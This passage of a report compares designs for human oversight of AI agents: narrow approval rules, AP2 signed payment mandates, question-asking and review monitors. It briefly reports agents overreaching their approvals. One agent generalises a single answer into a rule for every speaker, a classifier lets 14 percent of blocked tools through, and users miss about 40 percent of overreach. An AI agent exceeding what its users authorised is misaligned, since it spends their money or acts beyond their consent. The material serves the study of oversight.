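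Narrower rules could be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals of messages to one person and propose a rule for that person alone. The user should confirm the rule, because DoubleAgents, the seminar organizer, turned one answer about one speaker into a rule for all speakers. Software also has to recognize which actions a rule covers, and in a separate simulation, the language model that sorted tools into categories let through 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that agents can come up with actions nobody listed in advance, so they consider it more practical to limit which files, accounts and other resources an agent can reach.

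### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies want an approval that a shop or a bank can check for itself. Under AP2, the user's approval becomes a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is also developing a way for companies to see what a consumer authorized.

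The first version had intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Each can be closed, for one finished purchase, or open, for any purchase that meets certain conditions. A closed Checkout Mandate roughly corresponds to the old cart mandate, and an open one to the old intent mandate.

In AP2's direct mode, the user signs a closed mandate to confirm goods the agent has already selected, perhaps without knowing the alternatives. In its autonomous mode, she signs an open mandate, and the agent selects later within her limits. An open mandate gives her more influence over the rules but less over the particular item, which she may first see when it arrives.

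AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most 1,000 dollars. Software can easily check the price. The standard constraints in version 0.2 cover things like permitted sellers, acceptable items, amounts and payment dates, but none can express "close to the main stage". So either the mandate lists acceptable tickets, or the agent decides what counts as close when it buys.

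The agent also drafts the mandate, so it has interpreted the request before the user signs anything. AP2 has some protection against misunderstandings. The agent must repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and the user approves the mandate on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model. A seller who is unsure whether the goods fit the request can also require the user to come back and confirm.

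The manager in the hotel case could sign an open mandate that lists three acceptable hotels, or one that sets only a ceiling of 200 euros. Her signature would be equally valid in both cases, but with the list the agent has cut 240 hotels to three before she signs, while with only the ceiling it makes the whole selection afterwards. Free cancellation isn't a standard constraint, so a developer would have to define it. That looks feasible, since the documentation's sample purchase already includes the shop's return policy.

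### Which choices each design exposes

| Design | Open choices it can expose | When the user sees them | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aporia | Those the agent turns into questions, and any the user adds | Before the work | Questions in groups of five, and tests to inspect |
| Evidence-grounded review | Those the monitor finds in the record | Before dependent work, or at the end | A few questions and a final review |
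| Consequence display | How earlier steps affect the pending action | When the agent asks for approval | About 33 seconds per decision |
| User-written rules | Kinds of action the user can name in advance | Before the work, and again under "ask" | About two minutes for 18 actions |
| Closed mandate | The terms of one finished purchase | Before payment | One check per purchase |
| Open mandate | The limits on a later purchase | Before the agent buys | One check per task |

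Wang and colleagues surveyed agent products and judged that approving each action gives strong protection but takes the most attention, while written policies give fairly strong protection but are hard for ordinary users to write. They found no kind of safeguard that combined strong protection with little effort. Their ratings are qualitative, and Yan's experiment suggests that they rated protection too highly. In that experiment, simple rules took little time to write but protected people least, and even people asked to approve every action let through about 40 percent of the overreach.

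The designs can work together because they expose different choices. An Aporia-style question could establish what the manager means by "quiet" before the search begins. A closed mandate would then stop the agent from changing the refund terms, and she could let it rank similar hotels. None of the designs would reveal a guesthouse missing from the booking platform, because neither she nor the agent would know it existed. Tendencies in the model that leave no trace in the record, such as a habit of picking the first listing, would also be hard to detect.

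All of these designs use the same person's attention, so the cost of a question includes its effect on her later answers. Suppose an unnecessary question about breakfast tires the manager and lowers *q* by 0.02 for a later choice with an expected loss of 1,500 euros. That adds 30 euros to the expected loss, six times the interruption's apparent cost of 5 euros.
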